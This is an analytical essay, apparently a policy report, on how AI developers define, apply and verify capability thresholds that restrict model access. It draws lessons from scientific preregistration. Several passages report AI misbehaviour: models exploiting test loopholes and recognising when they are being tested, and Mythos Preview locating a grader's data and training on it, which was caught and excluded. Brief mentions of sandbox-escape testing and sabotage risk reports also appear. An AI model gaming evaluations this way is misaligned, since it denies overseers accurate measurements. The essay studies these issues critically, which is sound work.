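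Anthropic's thresholds are further still from an access rule. Since February 2026 its policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. It also plans to improve security and keep complete logs of AI development at that level. Apart from some promises that depend on what competitors do, the policy does not require Anthropic to withhold the model from anyone.

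*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. That is a purpose, but an exit condition would also need a test of whether the measures had kept up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps "which we hope to formalize over time", so in this case the restriction came before the written rule.

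Companies also reserve the right to restrict models that cross no threshold. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, and Google allows for stricter measures than its framework specifies. This is prudent, but it means that outsiders can infer little about motive from a release below the threshold, since the rule did not require it.

### Exact numbers and broad wording

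Anthropic began with fairly exact rules and moved away from them. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing power, so that a model would not reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. After a year, the company reviewed its own compliance and recorded the results on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tasks with others that it considered better. The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

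Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. They were noticed because the policy contained numbers and named tasks. If it had only required "regular" testing, no one could have said that a test was three days late. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility, so it extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement to make the case, using the best tests at the time, that a model was far enough from a threshold.

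The argument for that change is strong. Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". It had also come to believe that reaching one of its early thresholds, for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own, did not justify the stronger safeguards attached to it. A company that could not revise such a rule would have restricted harmless models.

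A developer can also game a number without breaking the rule, by training a model on material that resembles the test or stopping just short of the score. OpenAI's measure of research speed would be vulnerable in another way, because it depends on how long a "generational" improvement takes. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3. A company that released many smaller updates could speed up greatly without producing anything it had to call a generation. The 2024 baseline will also become harder to apply as methods change.

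If a trigger is worded broadly, the developer has to decide later what it meant, even if it includes a number. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its old threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published two weeks later, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive.

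In April Anthropic chose the faster improvement in capabilities. In its example, a year of ordinary progress combines three times as much computing power with methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity may achieve far less, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double its output.

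It was also unclear whether "double" meant double the earlier pace or double the pace without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, although an observer would see no acceleration. In July Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both clarifications are sensible, but the company settled the meaning of "double" twice in under five months, while its models were approaching the threshold.

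The threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet it. As Zinner notes, these statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. Including forecasts makes the threshold a better early warning but a poor trigger, since outsiders cannot observe what a company expects.

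A developer can combine the two styles by describing the danger broadly and making the other four parts exact. Outsiders can then use the broad description to judge whether the test still measures the danger, and the exact parts to judge whether the developer complied. The developer will have to replace the test from time to time, which is tolerable if it does so before learning how the next model scores.

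### A vague threshold, rewritten

The example below adapts Google's cyber threshold. Google has not proposed this version, and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software and build working attacks on them |
| Test and score | An outside laboratory chooses 40 up-to-date programs and keeps the list secret until the test ends. The model has 48 hours for each, on an isolated network. It meets the trigger if it builds a working attack on at least 10 |
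| Who decides, and by when | The laboratory, which the company names in advance, reports the score within 14 days of receiving the model. The head of safety publishes the score and the decision within another 7. If the laboratory cannot finish in time, the trigger counts as met |
| Who loses which access | The public loses help with finding and exploiting software flaws and keeps everything else. Anyone who maintains software or defends a network can apply for full access under published criteria, competitors included |
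| Exit condition | The restriction ends when an outside team fails, in 500 hours of trying, to get the blocked help from the public version. After 90 days it lapses unless the company publishes new results that justify renewing it |

The rule would work in both directions if it also barred the company from citing cyberattacks as a reason to restrict the model when it scores below 10. The only exception would be a restriction of up to 30 days, supported by published evidence of a danger the test missed.

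If a model scores 14, the company has to impose the restriction but gains little from it commercially, because ordinary customers still use the model and occupy chips, and rivals who defend networks can get access. If a model scores 6 and the company withholds it entirely because of hackers, then after the 30 days outsiders can see that it has broken its rule. The company can still give a shortage of chips as its reason instead.

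The rewritten trigger has drawbacks. It is narrower than Google's original, which covers any help with serious attacks, including deceiving employees into revealing passwords. A model could be excellent at such deception and still score zero on this test. The trigger will also become outdated. Once a freely available model can break 10 of the 40 programs, blocking the same ability in other models protects hardly anyone. The laboratory would also need to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, as OpenAI already specifies for its own tests, because a low score might otherwise only reflect refusals.

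Chance also affects the result of a test with only 40 programs. If the attempts are independent, a model that breaks one program in five on average will reach 10 about 27% of the time, and one that breaks three in ten will fall short about 20% of the time. Testing more programs would reduce both errors but cost more.

A comparable trigger for automated AI research would be harder to write, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures. A trigger could set a level for the first of these, but readers would still have to trust the evaluators. METR, an independent testing organisation, saw extensive internal data for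 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

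## Deciding and checking whether a threshold has been crossed

Publishing a threshold resolves little until someone applies it to a particular model. The developer has to choose tests, decide which version of the model to run them on, and judge what the scores mean. Outsiders then have to work out how much of this process they can check.

### From test to decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (effective May 2025), the company first asks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if its test results match what the earlier one would have achieved with four times the effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Staff then map the most likely routes to serious harm, test whether the model has the skills those routes require, and try to elicit those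 skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and decide, "ideally" within about a month.

Under this policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. It can therefore add safeguards without first showing that the model is dangerous.

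A company exercises discretion as soon as it picks which version of a model to test. A model changes throughout its training, and developers save copies, called snapshots, along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the highest scores from automated biology tests on several snapshots, including a version without the usual safeguards. This careful method makes the company less likely to underestimate the model. Tests with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran those on an earlier snapshot and relied on the automated scores to show that it was comparable. Similarly, Google ran its full set of weapons-related tests on an earlier version of its model and only a limited set on the final one, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

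The scores then need interpreting. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one if it can help skilled teams create new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The table shows some of the marks Anthropic used for Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mark | Result |
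|---|---|---|
| Over a dozen experts rate the model's help with a weapon from 0 to 4 | Lower threshold: a median of 2. Higher threshold: at least a third of the experts give a 4 | Median of 2; nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists use the model to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 4.3 |
| The model completes two long virology tasks by itself | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
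| The model answers virology questions that include images | The experts' average, 0.221 | 0.574 |

Mythos Preview met the expert mark for the lower threshold and passed both automated tests, but the biologists it helped still made too many serious mistakes. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. It found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed that threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

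Anthropic also had to interpret the wording of its higher threshold. It conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to skilled teams by making them more productive. It took the threshold to mean something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, found that Mythos Preview fell short of that, and said it would probably revise the wording. This interpretation is sensible, since almost any useful research tool would meet the threshold if it were read literally. But Anthropic explained the interpretation in the same document as the results, so outsiders could not tell whether it had chosen it before seeing the results.

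### Claude Opus 4 and "we cannot rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. ASL-3 was then Anthropic's standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

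Before the tests of Opus 4 were finished, Anthropic had planned to protect the model whether or not it had established the need. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed below the threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic acted early partly to be ready in time and partly to start learning from mistakes. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* repeats a TIME report that Opus 4 had also beaten earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons.

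Outsiders could not tell whether the policy required this decision or only permitted it, because Anthropic's announcement supported both readings. The company said that it must raise protections unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, but also that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

The restriction's narrowness is some evidence of sincerity. Separate AI models screened questions and answers for a small range of material, at first only on biological weapons, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. The screening used extra computing power, so it would have been a poor way to save chips. Anthropic also distinguished between models, judging that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. However, the company gained a reputation for caution, and it had narrowed ASL-3's security requirements shortly before having to meet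 them. It said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but gave no date for determining this.

The phrase "we cannot rule it out" added little to this evidence, but it was a good reason to act, because wrongly clearing a model could contribute to a catastrophe, while wrongly restricting it mostly inconveniences researchers. However, no affordable test can rule out much. In one trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent with the model's help, and none produced a plan that graders considered both highly dependent on the model and likely to succeed. If each participant had the same independent chance of producing such a plan, ten failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 participants, all of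 whom failed.

Almost any strong model will therefore have some possible danger that hasn't been ruled out, and the developer decides how thoroughly to test for it. Without falsifying anything, a company can run a small trial, stop there, and cite the result either as a reason to restrict the model or as reassurance that it can be released.

Saying that a model "cannot be ruled out" as having crossed a threshold is more informative if the developer has to resolve the doubt. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and later concluded that it had not. If a developer promises to decide by a fixed date, and lifts the restriction if it finds that the threshold has not been crossed, outsiders can at least see that the doubt could be resolved. They can also compare cases and ask whether the developer is equally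 unsure when a restriction would cost it money.

Anthropic took more than a year to go from being unsure about this kind of capability to reaching a judgment, and by then it was assessing different models. It later judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold.

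### When a model outgrows its tests

Developers can most easily show that a model is below a threshold by giving it a test that any model above the threshold would pass. For example, a model that cannot finish a programming task that takes an engineer a few hours cannot replace a researcher. Passing proves much less, because research also demands judgement over weeks or months. Once a model passes such tests, they can no longer show whether it has crossed the threshold.

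Mythos Preview had reached this stage by April 2026. In one automated research task, it made the code for training a language model run about 52 times faster. Anthropic equated a fourfold speedup on that task with four to eight hours of skilled human work. In another test, the model solved all 35 cybersecurity challenges on each of ten attempts. Anthropic wrote that these results left it with "approaches that involve more fundamental uncertainty", mainly performance trends and reports from its own staff.

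Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and compared how fast its models had improved before and after a chosen date. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the date as before it, depending on the date chosen. The policy's threshold for AI research was roughly a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI, so Anthropic had to determine whether AI had caused the speedup. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more of those details.

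Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because research also needs computing power.

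Anthropic relied most on the impression of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched their work. The officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic reached this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model" and admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for it. In July, Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5 on the same comparison with research staff.

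Anthropic deserves credit for describing the weakness plainly, and the officer may well have been right. But outsiders cannot replicate a judgement based on an impression, and the company would have faced extra obligations if it had found that the threshold had been crossed. The judgement did not determine who could use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic withheld the model over its cyber abilities and not under the policy.

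New and harder tests would help only partly. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests and to distinguish tests from real use. In one forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its solution on it. Anthropic caught this and excluded the result, but a developer has to look closely to notice such behavior.

### What outside testers have been able to confirm

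Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Outside partners found that an early snapshot could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier frontier model had done and which would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These results are the best kind of evidence that the stated danger was real, because the testers had no product to promote. But the public learned of them from Anthropic's own system card, which didn't name the organisations behind them, and the results cannot show why Anthropic restricted the model.

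**Third-party evaluators.** METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also tested Mythos Preview before its limited release. The access such evaluators get varies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a code of practice that covers access to a model's internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards, along with training information, time and computing power. It reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators used the ordinary programming interface, with settings that stopped the company from storing what they typed. This keeps test questions out of later training data, but the interface does not let testers look inside the model. The evaluators sent summaries of their first findings to Anthropic, which tried to reproduce them.

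Google's outside testers chose their own methods, and their results on weapons matched Google's. They too examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google says the final version was not materially more capable, but outsiders have to take its word for that. *Safety cases we can check together*, a LessWrong post, argues more generally that no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one customers use, or that the published transcript of a test is complete.

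**Independent reviews.** A reviewer of a company's internal records could establish things a tester cannot, such as whether staff ran the required tests before the decision and whether anyone overruled them. Companies have allowed little review of this kind. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, together with METR's review of it, as a pilot of a possible "future accountability process". METR's review came five months after the model's release and assessed the company's argument about risk, not whether the company had followed its procedures when it applied ASL-3.

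Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but only for "highly capable" models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this condition "a very high bar". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewers, so the company no longer has sole control over who inspects it.

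Some evidence is too dangerous to publish immediately, so it is released after a delay. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic follows the industry convention of waiting 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. Until then, the public has to rely on the company's own account. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

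The delayed evidence has since answered part of that objection. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and repaired 629 of the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Public security records now describe many of the flaws, so anyone with the expertise can examine them. But the figures combine Mythos with other Claude models, so they cannot show whether Mythos is better than its rivals.

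### Proving a date without revealing the contents

Outsiders often need to know whether a developer set a threshold before it had the result. The proposal *PRML* points out that developers usually report both in the same document, which doesn't show which came first. Anthropic had described some of its biology tests in earlier system cards, so readers can check those earlier descriptions. For a new or confidential test, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the threshold before running the test.

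A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. To prove that a pass mark existed before a test, a developer would take these steps:

1. Write the pass mark, the test and the exact version of the model in a file, and add a long random string.
2. Run the file through the hash function and publish the result.
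3. Have an independent body record the date, for instance a timestamping service that signs the hash together with the time.
4. Publish the original file after the test, so that anyone can run it through the same function and compare.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a good hash to the file, but without the random string, a rival who suspected a pass mark such as "10 out of 40" could hash every possible mark until one matched. The developer also can't feasibly swap the file later, because it would need two files with the same hash. With a hash of 224 bits, the length Anthropic used in April, finding such a pair would take around 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, or about 5 followed by 33 zeros.

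A matching hash proves that the file existed by the recorded date and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true or that the developer had not already run the test in private. A dishonest developer could also publish 40 hashes, one for each possible pass mark, and later reveal only the file that suits it. To guard against this, a developer would have to publish a complete list of its hashes and promise to reveal the file behind each one, and even then nobody could force it to keep the promise.

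Hashing is most useful for material that has to stay secret for a while. If a trigger is based on attacks against 40 programs, the outside laboratory could hash its list of programs before receiving the model, then later prove that the list had not changed. OpenAI could do the same with its unpublished indicative scores. Publishing the threshold itself is better than hashing it, because people cannot hold a company to a rule they have not read.

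Anthropic used hashes for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. They published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, with targets that included web browsers, the Linux operating system and a smartphone lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They also acknowledged the main limitation, which is that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, and "they could be empty".

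That list has grown into a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes by 2 November. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays visible and is marked as withdrawn, which makes it harder to hide mistakes. The dates are less reliable, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing therefore needs an independent copy of the page. The ledger also held about 2,300 more hashes than the number of flaws Anthropic had reported, and the countdown to releasing the details starts only when Anthropic makes a report.

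When Anthropic reveals the report behind a hash, software maintainers can check that the flaw is real, though not that Mythos found it without human help. The hashes can support Anthropic's account of what its models can do. But they don't record a capability threshold or a decision about access, and a company that had withheld the model for commercial reasons could have published the same hashes.

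## What preregistration of research shows about advance promises

AI companies have published capability thresholds only since 2023, which is too short a record to show whether the practice changes what they do. Scientists have made a similar promise for longer. Many researchers in medicine, psychology and economics file a plan before seeing their data, stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Others have since compared hundreds of these plans with the resulting papers.

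### Choosing the outcome after seeing the data

Suppose a team tests an ineffective drug and measures 20 things about its patients, from blood pressure to days in hospital. If the drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each measurement by luck, and the measurements are independent, the team has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). It can then write a paper about that measurement as though the trial had been designed to test it.

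Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones a trial planned. A team might drop a planned outcome, add a new one, or promote a minor one to the main result. Researchers can also invent a hypothesis to fit the results, or p-hack by trying different analyses until one looks impressive.

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) points out that seeing the data can influence the choice of analysis even when researchers are honest and aren't looking for a particular result. It cites a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 had statistically significant results, meaning ones that chance alone would rarely produce, but only 36 of the repeats did.

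A developer that wants to withhold a model because of a chip shortage can likewise search dozens of test results for a danger to cite.

Preregistration means filing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan in a time-stamped registry before seeing the data. A registry entry may contain much less, and often nobody reviews it. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes the required fields in the main economics registry as "skeletal". About half of the researchers who use it attach a detailed analysis plan, which the registry does not vet.

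A Registered Report is stricter than a plain registry entry. Researchers submit their plan to a journal before they do the study, reviewers criticize it, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. The researchers therefore have much less reason to cheat, since even a dull result will be published. A company's safety framework is closer to the plain registry entry, because the company can publish it without anyone else's approval and still profits from one outcome more than another.

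### Do advance plans change results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the result a trial mainly exists to measure. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only two of them (8%) found a benefit.

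Many things could explain such a drop, but Kaplan and Irvin also examined the registered trials' other results. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, about half of the registered trials could have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. The two groups of trials used placebos about equally often, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes any new treatment look less useful, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin also used a lenient standard for registration. Eighteen of the 25 trials had received their first funding before 2000, so many teams probably registered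 when their trials were well under way.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Psychologists' predictions are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective reporting probably accounts for much of the gap. Some of it may also exist because researchers choose the stricter format for ideas they already doubt.

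Parapsychology is a useful check on preregistration because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies from a parapsychology registry that opened in 2012 with unregistered experiments published over the same period. Among the registered studies, 16% of results were significant, compared with 46.6% among the others. If psychic powers do not exist, and each study ran a single test at the usual significance threshold, chance should produce about 5%. The registered studies seem to have produced some false findings, but far fewer than the unregistered ones.

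Brodeur and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a registry entry achieves much by itself. They collected 15,992 test results from randomized trials, published in 314 articles in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, unusually many results should fall just past the significance threshold and unusually few just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference in this pattern between the 83 preregistered articles and the rest.

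Brodeur and colleagues did find a difference among the preregistered articles. Forty-four had a full analysis plan, which says exactly which hypotheses the researchers will test and how. In the 2022 version of their paper, they reported that among results close to the threshold for statistical significance, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in articles with a plan. They also estimated that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one when there was a plan, compared with 2.09 times for articles registered without one.

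Researchers who volunteer a detailed plan may simply be more careful, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the pattern might not last if journals made plans compulsory. This matters less for judging an AI company's motives than for improving its conduct. If careful companies are the ones that choose to publish exact triggers, an exact trigger is evidence of care even if it constrains nobody. A law requiring every company to publish one would remove that evidence, though it might improve behaviour.

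### How often researchers depart from their plans

In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues compared registry entries with published trials and found discrepancies in the primary outcomes of 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%). They could determine whether the discrepancy favoured a significant result in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it did. If each discrepancy had been equally likely to go either way, 19 or more of the 23 would favour significance about once in 770 tries. The review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists the 31% figure alongside later ones from other specialties.

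Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and also tried to get the record corrected. They assessed the trials against CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows changes to outcomes if the paper declares and explains them. Fifty-eight trials (87%) did not meet this standard. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

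The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published most of those it received, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) rejected all of theirs.

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors thought inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people running the registries. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that deciding outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", although the letters objected only to undeclared changes. Editors at two journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but the papers they published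 included unplanned ones.

The editors had a point about proportion, since the 87% figure counts a missing minor outcome as a failure just as it does a switched primary one. Goldacre and colleagues also did not assess whether the changes made the treatments look better. The *New England Journal* had correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, and it had published or linked to far more of the original plans than most of its rivals, which made its papers easier to check.

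Psychologists did no better at first. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 departed from their plans at least once without fully disclosing it. Some departures were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. But changing the rules for excluding participants or the statistical analysis can turn a failed experiment into a successful one. Twelve studies changed their exclusion rules without fully disclosing it, and 13 did the same with their analysis.

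A February 2025 audit, *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses*, compared 100 randomly chosen preregistered meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, with their plans. All 100 had departed from their plans. The median number of departures was nine, and the median number of undisclosed departures was eight. The plans also left a lot open, typically covering 13 of the 23 decisions that the auditors looked for. Meta-analysts are in a similar position to AI developers, because the studies they pool already exist and they can look at the results before writing the plan.

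A smaller audit, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, October 2026), compared the first and latest versions of the registry entries for 54 trials, a method that would also suit safety frameworks. In 26 of the trials (48%), researchers had changed a primary outcome in a way likely to affect how people read the result. Fifty-one entries had some substantive change, and in 46 of those cases the researchers did not acknowledge it in either the registry notes or the published paper. They made nearly all the changes after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, or even after publication.

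Forbes and colleagues counted many kinds of changes, however. The most common was making a definition clearer or more specific, which is often an improvement. Two reviewers independently rated how serious the changes were, and they agreed on only 74% of the trials. Industry-funded trials were less likely to have major changes, though the sample is too small to rely on. Drug companies may be careful because they expect regulators to read the entries.

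### What AI companies could borrow

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that adjusting a threshold after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias, and it sets out a preregistered plan for testing its own proposed rules. Four features of preregistration seem worth carrying over to AI capability thresholds, though the evidence for them is uneven.

A preregistration's date is only useful if it comes before the researchers could have known the result. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its authors registered it before its end date. When they required registration before the start date, the number of preregistered articles fell from 83 to 29. They posted the plan for their own study after collecting the test results but before recording which articles were preregistered. They call the study exploratory because they cannot prove that they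 had not already run an analysis.

An AI company can test snapshots of a model months before releasing it, so a company that wants credit for committing in advance should also publish the date it began testing the model for the relevant danger.

The economics results suggest that detail matters more than registration itself. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* compared 103 plans written on an extensive form with 52 written on a shorter standard one. The extensive form left researchers less freedom, and peer-reviewed plans left less than unreviewed ones. AI companies could likewise use a common form with spaces for the score, the deadline and the exit condition, so that any omission would be obvious.

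The more detailed a promise is, the easier it is to break. When Claesen and colleagues could not tell whether a study had departed from a vaguely worded plan, they gave it the benefit of the doubt. They also excluded 11 of the original 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or because it lacked basic details. Ranking AI companies by broken promises would likewise favour those with the vaguest promises.

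A published plan needs a gatekeeper with the time to check work against it and the power to hold that work up. Even reviewers and editors may not read the plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles with public peer reviews. Only 18% of the reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10% discussed how it related to the finished paper. Software may make checking easier, and *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool for comparing registrations with papers. But Goldacre and colleagues had already made such comparisons by hand, and most of their letters still went unpublished.

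A journal has that power over a researcher, though it seldom uses it, but an AI company publishes its own system cards and releases its own models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes giving outside authorities a comparable role for risky AI research by requiring organizations to register their research plans. One advantage is that organizations would have fewer excuses. If forbidden research goes ahead, either the authority misjudged the plan or somebody evaded registration, which is itself a flagrant violation. The proposal concerns research, not access, but a company that had to file its triggers with an outside body would lose excuses in the same way.

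**Disclosed deviations.** A plan should allow departures. *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) notes that strict adherence prevents researchers from dealing with problems they did not foresee, and treats explaining the departure as the accepted norm. The best disclosures also show what difference the change made. One of the psychology studies disclosed that it had excluded four participants under a rule that was not in its plan, and reported that including them changed none of the results.

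A developer could do this whenever it revises a threshold, by applying both the old and new wording to its next model and publishing both results. If the results agree, the revision made no difference to that model and there is little to argue about. If they differ, outsiders know what the revision allowed the company to do.

The audits also suggest how to interpret a company's undisclosed revisions. When 24 of 27 research teams leave something out, most of them are probably being careless, so nondisclosure alone is weak evidence of bad faith. The direction of the changes is better evidence. That 19 of 23 discrepancies favoured a significant result is more troubling than any of the totals, and anyone who audits safety frameworks should record whether each undisclosed change made the company's commitments easier or harder to meet.

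### Where the comparison fails

Researchers are known to want positive results, so when positive results become rarer after registration, it is reasonable to think that registration has curbed that bias. But an AI company may be tempted either to release a dangerous model because customers are waiting or to withhold a harmless one because it is short of chips. If restrictions became more common after companies published their thresholds, the rate alone would not show whether the companies had become more careful or had found a better excuse for restricting access.

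Researchers, like AI developers, write their own plans, but they rely on some standards they did not invent. If they name death as the primary outcome of a heart trial, they cannot later reinterpret whether a patient died, and the 5% convention for significance applies to all of them. An AI developer chooses the danger, the test and the passing score without needing anyone's approval, whereas a journal can reject a weak plan for a Registered Report.

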